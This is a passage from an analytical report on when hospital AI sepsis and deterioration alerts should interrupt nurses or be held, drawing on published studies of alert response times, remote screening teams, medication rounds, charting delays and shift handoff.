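Sepsis doesn't always do harm at a steady rate. A patient may look stable for hours and then go into shock. Suppose delay does no harm for 20 minutes and then does 10 units a minute, p is 0.2, and nurses take an average of ten minutes to reach a breakpoint. After the first 20 minutes, each minute of waiting does 2 units of harm on average, while the chance of avoiding the interruption is worth only 0.8 units (C divided by the average wait). The alert should therefore interrupt at 20 minutes if the nurse hasn't reached a breakpoint by then. A hospital that had measured h only over the first 20 minutes would have put it at zero and let the alert wait indefinitely.

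Achlioptas and Horvitz give a method for cases like this, in which the harm per minute rises to a peak and then falls. It requires knowing the shape of the curve, which a ward doesn't know in advance for any particular patient, but the ward can keep checking the patient. If the patient's score or blood pressure gets worse while an alert is waiting, the alert should move up to the class that interrupts. How well this works depends on how often the score is updated. With an hourly score like COMPOSER's, a patient could get much worse during a 40-minute wait without a new score to show it.

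Nobody seems to have measured C or h for sepsis alerts, which is a harder problem. If clinicians on the example ward decided that an interruption was as bad as two minutes' delay rather than eight, the break-even wait would drop from 40 minutes to 10. If they chose 30 minutes, it would rise to 150 minutes. The formula is therefore more useful for ranking alerts than for setting exact limits. If two alerts are equally urgent but one is four times as likely to be right, its limit should be a quarter of the other's, whatever the values of C and h.

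C and h also concern different people, because the interruption endangers the patient whose medicine the nurse is preparing, while the delay endangers the flagged patient. Adding C and h treats these harms as interchangeable. A hospital can defend this in a general rule, but it may not satisfy either patient's family.

The formula also assumes that only one alert is waiting. If two alerts are waiting for the same nurse and one interruption would deliver both, each minute of waiting does twice as much harm, while the harm from the interruption stays the same. With p at 0.2 for each alert, the break-even wait falls from 40 minutes to 20.

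Once a nurse stops to answer alerts, she also has to choose which patient to check first. For example, two alerts may be waiting, one with a 20% chance of being right and the other with an 80% chance. If each patient takes ten minutes to check, checking the likelier one first causes an expected delay of 0.2 × 10, or 2 minutes, for a patient who needs care. The opposite order causes an expected delay of 8 minutes. A screen that lists alerts in order of arrival doesn't help her choose.

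### How much delay matters

Researchers have studied delayed responses most closely in the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a machine-learning sepsis system at five Johns Hopkins hospitals. TREWS puts an icon on the clinician's patient list. It sends no pop-up or page and doesn't require a response. A physician, nurse practitioner or physician assistant can open the icon, see what raised the score, and record whether the patient has sepsis. A nurse can screen the alert first and pass it on after finding signs of a new or worsening infection or a change in mental state.

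*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) covered 469,419 hospital visits over two years. TREWS flagged 31,591 of them, and 8,033 of those (25%) met the researchers' definition of sepsis, so p was close to the example ward's 0.2. Reaching that figure also meant delaying some alerts. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a study of clinicians at one of the hospitals, reports that the version there waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting anyone, because providers had asked for that.

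Clinicians recorded a judgment on 53% of TREWS alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. That is a good response for an icon they were free to ignore. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at one major health system acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023. Still, nearly half of the TREWS alerts had no recorded judgment after an hour, although some clinicians may have treated the patient without recording anything. An icon alone would therefore be a poor way to deliver an alert with a 40-minute limit.

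Henry and colleagues then looked at septic patients who had no antibiotic order when the alert appeared. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the first antibiotic order came 1.85 hours earlier than when the clinician dismissed it or hadn't answered by then. (This is a difference in medians, adjusted for how sick the patients were and for other factors.)

The researchers chose three hours to match treatment guidelines and did not test whether patients did better with an answer in one hour than in three, so the result does not prove that an alert can safely wait three hours. Part of the 1.85-hour difference also follows almost by definition from how the groups were chosen. A doctor who confirms an alert has just decided that the patient has sepsis and will normally order antibiotics next, while the comparison group includes patients whose doctors had decided they did not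 have sepsis. When the researchers counted any judgment recorded within three hours, whether or not it confirmed the alert, the difference shrank to 1.12 hours.

Busy teams may also explain some of the gap. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* raises the possibility that patients whose alerts waited more than three hours had a smaller or overwhelmed team, and would have done worse with or without the alert. Roy Adams, one of the researchers, told Freethink that such factors had little effect on how clinicians responded. But clinicians were less likely to answer promptly if their unit had received many alerts in the previous 24 hours. They were also more likely to dismiss alerts for patients who had sepsis on evening and night shifts. Two of the researchers and Johns Hopkins stand to earn money from the system.

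*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two randomised trials in emergency departments. In one, with 598 septic patients, a warning flag in the record and an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients in the alert group also spent more days alive and out of hospital over the next four weeks (a median of 24.1 days against 22.5). In the other, at a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert raised the share of septic patients who got antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. The median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46, so most of the benefit probably went to patients who would otherwise have waited longest.

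Trials like these are still uncommon. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, and only three measured effects on patients or their care. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care* pooled 36 studies of automated sepsis alerts of all kinds, published up to the end of 2021, and estimated that patients were 29% less likely to die with alerts than without. Only six of the 36 studies were randomised. The researchers used the other 30 as the starting point for their estimate, so its apparent precision depends heavily on the weaker studies.

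The newest large study, *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Kim, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), concerns general deterioration. It compared 164,761 admissions before and after three Korean hospitals installed DeepCARS, software that estimates the risk of cardiac arrest within 24 hours from four vital signs. DeepCARS displayed alerts to bedside nurses and physicians but did not require a response, and the hospitals added no staff. After adjustment for differences between patients, cardiac arrests on the wards fell by 21% and deaths in hospital by 15%.

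If faster treatment saved those lives, the time from alert to treatment should have fallen too. It was 2.6 hours shorter for stronger or additional antibiotics and 16.3 hours shorter for critical care, but either difference could be due to chance. Other improvements at the hospitals over the same years might explain some of the fall in deaths. Four of the nine researchers work for the company that makes the software. Kim and colleagues cite a large randomised trial in which an accurate AI system did not improve patients' outcomes.

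Together, these studies give a hospital good reason to think that alerts can speed up treatment, and some reason to think that they save lives. They don't provide a value for h, because all of them compared alerts with no alerts, or quick responses with slow ones. None compared holding the same alert for ten minutes with holding it for 40.

### The bedside nurse, the physician or someone elsewhere

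Limiting how long the nurse may take does little good if the alert then waits for someone else to act. At San Diego, COMPOSER alerts the nurse, who can examine the patient but needs a doctor to order antibiotics. TREWS mostly relies on physicians and others who can order treatment but may be with another patient when the icon appears. Duke University Hospital tried having a nurse elsewhere in the hospital look at the alert first.

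Duke's Sepsis Watch, which is unrelated to the similarly named Ochsner button, estimates every hour each emergency patient's chance of developing sepsis within four hours. It shows the patients as coloured cards in an app. Nurses from the rapid response team, who normally go to patients whose condition suddenly worsens, watch the cards remotely. If a card turns red for high risk, or black because the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, the nurse reads the chart and phones the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse follows up until the team has ordered and completed the sepsis bundle.

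Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians. The nurses liked the system better than the physicians did. Bedside nurses no longer had to sort the alerts, but calls about them could still interrupt physicians. One physician described the call as "a random call at a random time that's completely disruptive to workflow" and said it was even less helpful when it contained nothing new.

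Often the alert contained nothing new. Another physician said that ordering blood cultures reliably brought a call from Sepsis Watch an hour later. The doctor had already considered infection, and the model had apparently picked up the order. Under the break-even formula, an alert like that belongs in a list, if anywhere.

Screening also takes time. Some of the remote nurses were uneasy judging a patient from a chart with little information, and waited for more before calling. If the physician was busy, for example with a cardiac arrest, a nurse might need an hour or two to reach them. The nurses also found it hard to press their case with doctors who didn't know them. One said it would be different if she were in the emergency department. After the call, the physician still had to find the resident and the bedside nurse to pass the message on.

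Delays of that size can make a deferral limit pointless. If a bedside nurse answers within 40 minutes but then takes two hours to reach a physician, the patient can wait up to two hours and 40 minutes. A hospital should set the limit by working backwards from when treatment needs to begin. Suppose the target is antibiotics within three hours of the alert, and a ward usually needs 100 minutes to reach a doctor, get the order, fetch the drug and give it. The alert can then wait at most 80 minutes, even if the formula allows longer.

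Remote screening helps a ward mostly by raising p, the share of alerts that are right. Over ten days, the example ward gets 120 alerts, of which 24 are right. Suppose a remote nurse passes on 50 of them, including 22 of the 24. The ward nurses now get five alerts a day instead of 12, and 44% are right instead of 20%. That 44% is close to Elven Mitchell's estimate of about half for the central team at his Kaiser Permanente hospital. The break-even wait falls from 40 minutes to about 18, because each alert that reaches the ward is now more likely to be right. Any time the remote nurse spends on the chart counts toward those 18 minutes. Alerts for two deteriorating patients never reach the bedside, so the alerts the remote nurse rejects need checking too.

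Hospitals have to pay for a remote team. If each review takes 15 minutes, the example ward would use three hours of a remote nurse's time a day. One post staffed around the clock could in theory cover eight such wards, but would cover fewer in practice because alerts don't arrive evenly spaced. Hospitals without a rapid response team would have to find the nurses first. Kim and colleagues cite an estimate that such a team costs a medium-sized American hospital more than $1 million over five years. They also note that an earlier study by Escobar and colleagues, which had good results, involved large increases in staff.

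Another option is to send the alert to whoever is free. In *CANoE*, Nava-Muñoz and Morán (2012) designed a notification system for nursing homes that ranks caregivers by how urgent the event is, how near they are and how busy they are. If two caregivers are equally close to a resident who needs help at once, the available one gets high priority and the very busy one gets medium. Each caregiver sees their own priority and decides whether to go.

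Sending an alert to whichever caregiver is free works well when a resident gets up without help, since any caregiver can steady them. It works less well for sepsis, because a nurse from the next bay doesn't know whether a patient's confusion is new. That nurse could still repeat the vital signs while the patient's own nurse finishes with an infusion, which would make a longer wait safer. But the software would need data on which nurses are busy, and nurses may object to being tracked that closely.

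### When alerts outnumber the people who can check them

On the example ward, one alert per nurse per shift leaves enough time to check every patient. That changes if a hospital lowers its alert threshold, adds alerts for other conditions, or gives one small team the alerts from many wards. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) modelled mathematically what happens when staff don't have time to check every patient.

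In the model, an algorithm scores a group of people and flags those above a threshold. Flagging raises the chance that someone will request a service for them, but some requests are for people who weren't flagged. If there are more requests than places, the service picks requests at random, much like a team taking calls in the order they arrive. The goal is to serve as many people who need the service as possible.

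Chan and colleagues give an example with 100 people, in which a flag raises each person's chance of a request from 10% to 60%. Need is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the algorithm ranks everyone correctly. Flagging the top 40 people produces about 30 requests, 24 for them and 6 for everyone else. If the service has 40 places, ten go unused, so it should flag the top 60 people to fill all 40. If it has only ten places, it should flag only the top 30, because requests for people with less need are taking places from people with more.

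One of the two mistakes is more serious than the other. In the example, moving from 40 flags to 60 when there are 40 places raises the total need served by about a quarter. Moving from 40 flags to 30 when there are ten places raises the average need of those served only from 0.70 to 0.71. A hospital with too few staff is unlikely to gain much from a small change in threshold if its system behaves like this one.

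The choice of threshold can matter more with realistic data. In a simulation based on a sepsis warning system at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals, commonly used thresholds served up to 40% fewer patients in need than the best threshold. The model that ranked patients better was not always the better one to install. One model had an AUC, a measure of ranking ability where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, of 0.806, and another had 0.826. With each at its best threshold, the first model served up to 22.8% more patients in need in some conditions. This can happen because AUC covers every possible threshold, while a hospital with little capacity will use only the high ones.

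Suppose ten wards like the example ward send their alerts to one central team. The team gets 120 alerts a day, 24 of them correct, and has time to check 60. If it checks them in the order they arrive, it will find about 12 of the 24 patients who are deteriorating. If 30% of the 60 highest-scoring alerts are correct and 10% of the rest are, the team will find 18 when the hospital raises the threshold so that only the top 60 reach it.

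The team needs a higher threshold because alerts arrive around the clock. If it could see the whole day's alerts at once, it could get the same result by working down from the highest score, but a patient with a middling score at 9 a.m. shouldn't wait until midnight in case someone sicker turns up. The other 60 alerts include six patients who are deteriorating, so all 60 should go to the ward's list, where the nurses already looking after the patients can check them.

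In the basic model, requests for unflagged people are random, though Chan and colleagues include a version in which they follow real need. On a ward, such a request may come from a nurse worried about a patient the software has missed, and nurses' worry predicts deterioration. But a team busy with false alerts will be slow to answer her.

Their model also assumes that each flag has the same effect however many there are. The Johns Hopkins results suggest otherwise, since clinicians there were less likely to answer an alert promptly after a day with many others. If that holds elsewhere, each extra false alert takes up time and makes staff slower to answer the next correct one, which strengthens the case for sending fewer alerts.

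## Timing alerts around medication rounds, charting and handoff

On the example ward, an ordinary sepsis alert may be delayed by up to 40 minutes, so there is some flexibility in when the software shows it. On a medication round, the nurse needs to finish a dose before anything distracts her. When she is charting, she is already looking at a patient's numbers, so an alert about that patient may fit what she is doing. At handoff, an alert can be left with neither nurse responsible for it.

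Nobody seems to have compared AI alerts timed around medication rounds, charting and handoff with AI alerts that weren't. The nearest evidence comes from studies of prescribers, older rule-based alerts and patient call systems.

In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (Bell, Garfield and colleagues, 2018), observers followed 18 staff on three cardiac wards in a London hospital and recorded 119 rule-based alerts. Prescribers overrode 80% of the 56 alerts that appeared on ward rounds, when the team goes from bed to bed making decisions, compared with 51% of the 63 that appeared at other times.

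Much of the difference came from an alert to assess the patient's risk of blood clots. Prescribers overrode it 14 times out of 15 on ward rounds and 6 times out of 19 at other times. Junior doctors usually did these assessments in the afternoon, and on the round they had no time to do one before the team moved on. The other alert was a reminder to review antibiotics, which teams did on the round anyway. Prescribers overrode it 76% of the time on rounds and 59% at other times, a smaller difference that could be due to chance.

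A nurse may likewise dismiss a sepsis alert because she can't act on it at that moment. Making the alert harder to close would not help her. The clot alert came back for every medicine until the prescriber completed the assessment or chose to override it. One prescriber admitted sometimes forgetting the override button, and as a result a patient's potassium was never prescribed.

### Medication rounds

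In hospitals with barcode scanning, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and each drug, the electronic record system checks them against the order, and she signs that she has given the dose. Once she starts scanning, an alert about another patient should wait until she has signed for the last dose for the patient in front of her. It can then appear before she opens the next patient's record.

The software should release alerts between patients rather than at the end of the round. Suppose the nurse spends eight minutes on each of her five patients. The round takes 40 minutes, which equals the deferral limit, but it has a natural pause every eight minutes. An alert that arrives at a random moment waits four minutes on average for the next pause, and that delay causes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 units of harm. Waiting for the end of the round takes 20 minutes on average and causes 4 units, while interrupting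 her mid-dose causes 8.

When a nurse is preparing a patient's medicines, alerts about that patient need different timing from other alerts. If falling blood pressure triggered the alert and the next tablet lowers blood pressure, she needs to know before she gives the tablet. The software should show such an alert when she opens the medication record, before the first scan. If the alert arrives later, it should appear before she gives the next dose, even though that is a bad time to interrupt her, because it may change what she ought to do.

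Clinicians can also miss an alert that is held for later. Blecker, Pandya and colleagues (2019), in *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support*, asked 12 prescribers at a New York hospital to try two versions of a rule-based reminder about a heart failure drug. One popped up when they began to order blood tests. The other was a link in a checklist at the side of the screen.

Seven of the 12 participants did not quickly notice the link, and the researchers had to point it out. Four of those seven had already used the pop-up version, so they knew such a reminder existed but still did not look for it. Others said they put off such alerts and then forgot them. The participants included four nurse practitioners but no bedside nurses, and they worked through an invented case in a laboratory. On a real ward, with more on the screen and more to do, people might miss the link even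 more often.

The pop-up was easier to see than the checklist reminder, but it annoyed people, and one participant described dismissing pop-ups almost unread when there were many. A second-year resident suggested leaving the reminder in the checklist and having it pop up if nobody has looked at it by the end of the day. The same approach would need a much shorter time limit for a sepsis alert. An icon could appear at once, and a pop-up could follow at the next pause between patients, or when the time limit ran out if no pause came.

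Preferences also varied by job. A second-year resident who reviewed every patient's checklist at the end of the day was happy with the link, while a first-year resident who entered most of the orders thought the pop-up would be useful. Charge nurses and bedside nurses may differ in a similar way. A charge nurse who reviews the whole ward's list every four hours can work from icons, but a nurse halfway through a medication round probably won't open the list.

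### Alerts on the nurse's phone

During a medication round, the nurse may be at a bedside or in the drug room when an alert is due, so some hospitals will want to send it to her phone. *Better managing technology-mediated interruptions in the ICU*, by Srinivas, Reddy and Faiola, examines what such a message should contain. The researchers first observed staff in an intensive care unit where phones and pagers did not show what a call was about. One resident on morning rounds was paged with only a callback number, left the team to make the call, and missed part of the discussion.

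The researchers then showed 12 intensive care staff, half of them nurses, pictures of text messages about patients. Some messages included the patient's current vital signs, with abnormal values in red, and some had a coloured background to show what priority the sender gave them. For each message, the staff said whether they would respond at once, respond later or do nothing.

When messages included vital signs, staff were less inclined to interrupt their work for a low-priority message than for a high-priority one. Without vital signs, the stated priority made little difference. One participant had not noticed the background colour, and added that a nurse might call a message important when the participant would not. An alert that shows a nurse a blood pressure of 84 over 50 should therefore be more useful than one that only has a red background.

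But the staff were also more willing to respond immediately when a message included vital signs, so this design might not reduce interruptions overall. They gave similar answers whether the scenario had them busy in a patient's room or sitting in the cafeteria. It's hard to believe they would behave the same way in both places, so the study is better evidence of what staff want to see on a phone than of what they would do while caring for a patient.

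Staff worried that they would forget a message if they put it off, and suggested an option to be reminded in an hour. On the example ward, an hour would exceed the 40-minute limit, so the phone should offer only reminder times within that limit.

Phone alerts can also create urgency by accident. *Technology scripts in care practice* (Chang, Kuoppamäki and Östlund, 2022) reports a researcher's observations of assistant nurses in two Swedish nursing homes, where residents pressed a wristband button to call for help. If the assistant nurses did not notice an alarm on their phones within 30 seconds, they had to take extra steps to find out what they had missed. Their employers did not hold them to this limit, but many stopped what they were doing to check each alarm as it came in. A sepsis alert that is meant to wait should stay on the screen until the nurse has time to read it.

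### Charting

A nurse who has just recorded a pulse of 125 is thinking about that patient and may still be at the bedside. A good time for an alert about a patient is therefore right after the nurse saves that patient's vital signs, at least when she records them promptly.

*Impact of using data from electronic protocols in nursing performance management* describes a hospital where nurses enter vital signs on handheld devices. Once a nurse has entered a full set, the device calculates an early warning score, which adds up points for each abnormal value, and displays any action she must take. Reading the result is the last step of recording vital signs, so she doesn't have to leave another task to do it.

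The score also determines when the next set is due, from 30 minutes for the sickest patients to 12 hours for the most stable. A white clock appears on the screen when less than a quarter of the interval is left. It turns amber when the set is due, and red when it is overdue by 30% of the interval, which is nine minutes for the sickest patients and more than three and a half hours for the most stable. The color changes signal a growing delay without interrupting anyone.

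Even so, the hospital found that nurses took vital signs at different rates by day and night after it introduced the devices. *Impact of Electronic Versus Paper Vital Sign Observations on Length of Stay* reports that earlier studies of such systems had conflicting results, so it isn't clear that patients do better with them.

Thieme, Rajamohan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges for Responsible AI Design and Workflow Integration in Healthcare*, make a more general case for this kind of design. They interviewed 15 clinical staff about software that checks X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes. They argue that hospitals should build AI into the safety checks staff already do, instead of treating it as a separate thing for staff to verify. Reviewing a new set of vital signs is one of those checks.

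The alert should appear before the nurse leaves the patient's page. If she is entering several patients' vital signs in a row and the alert arrives one patient late, she may mix up the two patients. The alert also shouldn't cover the values she has just entered, since she may want to check them for a typing error. If a nursing assistant enters the vital signs, the alert has to reach the nurse as well.

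An alert can also come before the data that clinicians want to see. *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* describes an emergency department system that at first alerted staff one hour after a patient arrived. Clinicians tended to reject alerts based on vital signs alone and were reluctant to accept one without a raised white-cell count, but only about 20% of patients had a white-cell result at one hour. The developers then moved the alert to 90 minutes. Its accuracy barely changed, but clinicians trusted it much more.

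That delay is a serious drawback, even if it increases trust, because every septic patient whom the system would have flagged at one hour now waits another 30 minutes. Showing the alert at one hour with a note that the blood count is pending might be enough, though nobody tested that. In other systems, waiting for the blood count may improve accuracy. Wong and colleagues excluded the Epic model's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because the developer had found that those scores varied too much.

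### Late charting makes late alerts

A sepsis model can't use a blood pressure reading until the nurse records it. A poster from Lurie Children's, a hospital in Chicago, describes two habits that delay charting. In back charting, the nurse measures vital signs and records them later. In batch charting, the nurse enters several sets for a past period at once. According to the poster, these delays affect the decision support in the hospital's Epic record system.

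Linking monitors to the record doesn't necessarily prevent delays in charting vital signs. At Lurie, nurses can pull vital signs from the monitor remotely, and the hospital thinks this may contribute to the delays. Presumably, nurses who know the monitor is storing the readings have less reason to file them right away. The hospital planned to teach 95% of its inpatient and emergency nurses to enter vital signs promptly.

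Teaching will help only those nurses who have time to act on it. In the Nurse.com article *Study finds delays in nurses entering patient data in electronic health records*, nurses said they recorded pain scores late because they were too busy, were talking with patients or families, forgot, or grouped several patients' scores together to save time. They suggested lighter workloads, and mobile devices for units without a computer in every room.

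Nurses interviewed for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* also described charting late. One said she sometimes noticed a missed assessment just before going home and quickly filled it in. Another ticked off all the morning's patient-education items at noon, whatever time they had been due. Neither was talking about vital signs, but a model that uses nursing assessments would get those late too.

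Even a well-organised nurse can delay an alert by charting vital signs at the end of a round. *How long do nursing staff take to measure and record patients* timed staff on 16 English wards and found that each set of vital signs took about five minutes, not counting interruptions. A nurse on the example ward would need 25 minutes for her five patients. If she enters all the numbers at the end, the first patient's will be about 20 minutes old. The Epic model updates its scores every 15 minutes, so up to 35 minutes can pass between the measurement and the alert. With an hourly score like COMPOSER's, the delay could be 80 minutes.

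Batch charting also makes alerts arrive in bursts. Suppose all six nurses on the example ward take vital signs soon after 10 a.m. and enter them at noon, and three patients' scores go over the threshold. The three alerts arrive almost together. If a remote nurse screens them and needs 15 minutes for each, the third alert waits half an hour before she opens the chart. A hospital that sees such a burst may conclude that it needs more staff to answer alerts, when earlier charting would have spread the alerts out.

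The hospital also has to decide when the deferral limit starts. If it starts at noon, the nurse has until 12:40, two hours and 40 minutes after a measurement taken at 10:00. Under the break-even formula, the lost time makes no difference, because if harm grows steadily, another ten minutes adds as much harm at noon as at 10:00. But if the hospital sets the limit by working backwards from when treatment should begin, the time has already run out by noon. Harm may also not grow steadily, and a patient whose blood pressure was a little low at 10:00 could be in shock by noon.

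An alert based on old measurements should show when they were taken, and it should interrupt at once if they are older than the limit. The first response should usually be a new set of vital signs, which takes about five minutes and may show that the problem has passed or become much worse.

### Handoff

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, says staff should hand patients over in a place free from non-emergency interruptions, according to *Bedside shift report*. A sepsis alert with a 40-minute limit can usually wait the few minutes it takes to report on one patient.

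Browning, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Electronic Medical Record–Enabled Versus Paper-Based Systems*, observed 60 nursing handovers on 12 wards in three Melbourne hospitals. Half were on wards with full electronic records and half on wards that mainly used paper. Handovers averaged about four minutes, and the researchers counted eight interruptions in roughly four hours of handovers.

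That is two interruptions an hour, far fewer than Hong and Lee counted in Korea. This low rate is hard to reconcile with the earlier finding that interruptions peak around handoff. The Melbourne nurses knew an auditor was watching, and colleagues may have kept away. Practice probably also differs between hospitals, so a hospital should count its own interruptions before deciding how much to protect its handoffs.

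Nurses discussed clinical alerts in 43% of handovers on the electronic wards and 27% on the paper wards. These alerts were standing safety flags, such as a need for infection control or a risk of aggression, and some patients may not have had any. Still, the figures give little reason to assume that nurses will mention an open sepsis alert without a prompt.

Showing alerts on a screen may not be enough to prompt nurses at handoff. *Nurses' Handover Satisfaction* reports that nurses in the study handed over mainly by talking and made little use of written tools or electronic records. Screens may also draw nurses away from patients. In Melbourne, 63% of handovers on wards with electronic records took place at the bedside, compared with 83% on wards with paper records, and nurses on the electronic wards included the patient or family less often. All the electronic wards were in one hospital,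 so the record system may not be the reason. A short list of open alerts on a phone or printed sheet would be easier to take to the bedside than a dashboard.

The handoff list should give the time of each alert, what the outgoing nurse has done about it and when the time limit expires. It should also include alerts she has already answered, because the software may not show them to the incoming nurse.

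In interviews for *Adopting an American framework to optimize nursing admission documentation*, nurses at an Australian health organisation said they often put off admission paperwork when a patient arrived during handover, medication administration or another admission. When a patient arrives around handoff, the model therefore has little data and neither the outgoing nor the incoming nurse knows the patient well, so neither should be reassured by a low score an hour after arrival.

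### Alerts late in the shift

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia used video to time nurses' responses to bedside monitor alarms. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* reports that response times rose by 15% with every hour of the shift. If that continued through a 12-hour shift, nurses would take more than four times as long to respond in the last hour as in the first.

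The slowdown may be less dangerous than it sounds. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP) says that nurses responded to alarms that needed action in less than a minute on average. They apparently judged well which alarms mattered. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) likewise found that nurses relied on clinical details and the situation to decide how to respond.

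Sepsis alerts are harder to judge at a distance than alarms for dangerous heart rhythms, which show what the problem is and which nurses in Philadelphia answered in 1.2 minutes. A sepsis score of 38 doesn't show what is wrong, and the patient may look much as they did an hour ago. A tired nurse could easily decide to leave such an alert for the next shift, which can be reasonable if someone on that shift knows about it.

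### An alert at 06:55

Suppose the night nurse on the example ward gets an ordinary sepsis alert at 06:55. Handoff begins at 07:00, and she goes home at 07:30. If the software follows only the 40-minute limit, the alert will expire at 07:35, five minutes after the nurse responsible for it has left.

The nurse could answer the alert before handoff at 07:00. A set of vital signs takes about five minutes, so she might just finish in time, but if the patient looks unwell she will have to call a doctor and start handoff late. She could instead pass the alert on during handoff, but she has five patients to report on at about four minutes each, so if she leaves this patient until last, she won't get to the alert for about 16 minutes.

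| What happens to the alert | When the day nurse hears of it | Time she has left | Longest wait from 06:55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night nurse checks the patient first | In the report, with the result | Not needed | About 5 minutes |
| Flagged patient reported first | By 07:04 | 31 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Flagged patient reported last | By 07:20 | 15 minutes | 40 minutes |
| Reported last, and the limit restarts | By 07:20 | 40 minutes | 65 minutes |
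| Nobody mentions it | Perhaps never | None | No limit |

The time limit shouldn't restart at handoff. A wait of 65 minutes does 0.2 × 65 = 13 units of harm on average, well over the 8 units an interruption would have caused. Restarting it would also give the night nurse an easy way to get rid of an alert. The simplest rule is to report first on patients with open alerts.

The day nurse should accept the alert by name in the record at the end of the patient's report. Until then, the night nurse is responsible for it. If the night nurse's five patients are going to two different day nurses, each alert should go to the nurse taking over that patient. The rule should send any alert that nobody has accepted by 07:30 to the incoming charge nurse, because the night charge nurse is probably going home too.

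The same problem arises with any ordinary alert between 06:50 and 07:30, and again in the evening. These two periods total 80 minutes a day, so if the ward's 12 daily alerts came at random, about two every three days would fall within them. The real number could be higher, because nurses who catch up on charting before they leave may set off alerts just as handoff begins. A hospital could reduce that number by asking nurses to enter their last set of vital signs by 06:30, which would leave time to check a flagged patient before the report.

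An alert in the class that interrupts at once should not wait for a medication round, charting or handoff to finish. If a patient's blood pressure is falling at 07:10, during handoff, both nurses are on the ward, and one can go to the patient while the other continues with the report. The rule should specify which nurse goes. The night nurse is a sensible choice because she knows whether the patient has changed.

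### How software can tell what a nurse is doing

To hold an alert until a medication dose or handoff report is finished, software has to detect when each one starts and ends. It can use data that many hospitals already collect, but each type can be misleading.

| Signal | What software infers from it | How it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Barcode scan | She is giving a medicine | The patient refuses the drug, and she never signs it off |
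| Login | She is charting | She walked away and left the screen open |
| Roster | She is responsible for this patient | She is on a break, or has swapped patients with a colleague |
| Location badge or phone | She is with a particular patient | She may be chatting or programming a pump |

Recorded times can also differ from real ones. A nurse interviewed for *Manifestations and Potential Consequences of Information Distortion in Electronic Nursing Records* said she and a doctor agreed on 8 units of insulin when the written order was for 6, and she gave it before the doctor updated the order. The recorded times still looked perfect. Software that relied on them would have placed the dose later than she gave it.

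On the example ward, the limit keeps the harm from a wrong guess fairly low. If the software wrongly classes a free nurse as giving medicines, it may hold an alert for the full 40 minutes. That does 0.2 × 40 = 8 units of harm on average, plus another 8 if she is busy when the alert appears. If it wrongly classes a busy nurse as free, the interruption does 8 units of harm. Without a limit, an alert could be held for six hours because nobody signed off a drug, which would do 72 units of harm. The limit must therefore be timed independently of the software's estimate of what the nurse is doing.

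Rosters are probably the most useful signal, because they identify who should get the alert. In *Implementation and experience of an innovative smart patient care system*, Wen, Bai and colleagues (2022) studied a ward in Taiwan that linked its patient call system to the hospital's staff schedule. Calls and bed-exit alarms went to the phone of the patient's assigned nurse on duty, who could use it to speak to the patient. Nurses on that ward took 59 seconds on average to deal with an alarm, compared with 146 seconds on three wards with the old system.

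The phones can't fully explain the faster responses on the new ward, since nurses dealt with only 31% of alarms there because they had seen them on a phone. The ward also had better bed sensors. The researchers saw no false bed-exit alarms there, while these made up 35% of all alarms on the other wards, so nurses on the new ward may have had more reason to hurry. Patients who press a button also usually want something right away, while most sepsis alerts don't involve such an immediate request.

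A roster is also inaccurate until someone enters the latest change. If a nurse gives her phone to a colleague before a sterile procedure, the software still lists her as the recipient. The colleague sees the alert, but any answer is recorded under the first nurse's name. A hospital could let nurses transfer their alerts to a named colleague for 20 minutes, with automatic return afterwards, instead of forbidding them to hand over their phones.

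Assistant nurses in the Swedish nursing homes had another way to share the work, because their phones showed which alarms colleagues had answered. But Chang and colleagues found that some staff didn't bother to mark an alarm as finished when the colleagues beside them already knew it was. If nurses did the same with a sepsis alert, a second nurse could go to the same patient or the alert could return needlessly. Software could prevent some of this by closing the alert automatically when a nurse saves a new set of vital signs and messages the doctor.

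A nurse's location is more useful for choosing where to show an alert than for guessing whether the nurse is busy. In the neonatal unit described in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, nurses were already in the infant's room for 35% of critical alarms, and their own care had probably set off many of these. Unlike a nurse at the station, a nurse who has just helped a patient out of bed can guess why the pulse is high.

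*Designing Guidelines for Mobile Health Technology* (Srinivas, Faiola and Mark) proposes a system that saves less urgent messages about a patient and delivers them when the clinician walks into that patient's room. On a medication round, the nurse would learn of an alert on reaching that patient's bed, before scanning anything. But if the flagged patient is the last of five, the nurse may not get there for half an hour, so the alert should still appear at an earlier pause if the limit is close.

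The same researchers suggest letting clinicians state when they are busy. A resident could mark himself as busy until 11, and the system would hold less urgent messages until then and deliver them together. Urgent ones would still get through. The researchers based the proposal on watching staff in one intensive care unit and did not test it. The approach doesn't require the hospital to track anyone, and the nurse knows better than any sensor whether she can be interrupted. However, as with Sasangohar's "Do Not Disturb" switch, she has to remember to use it.

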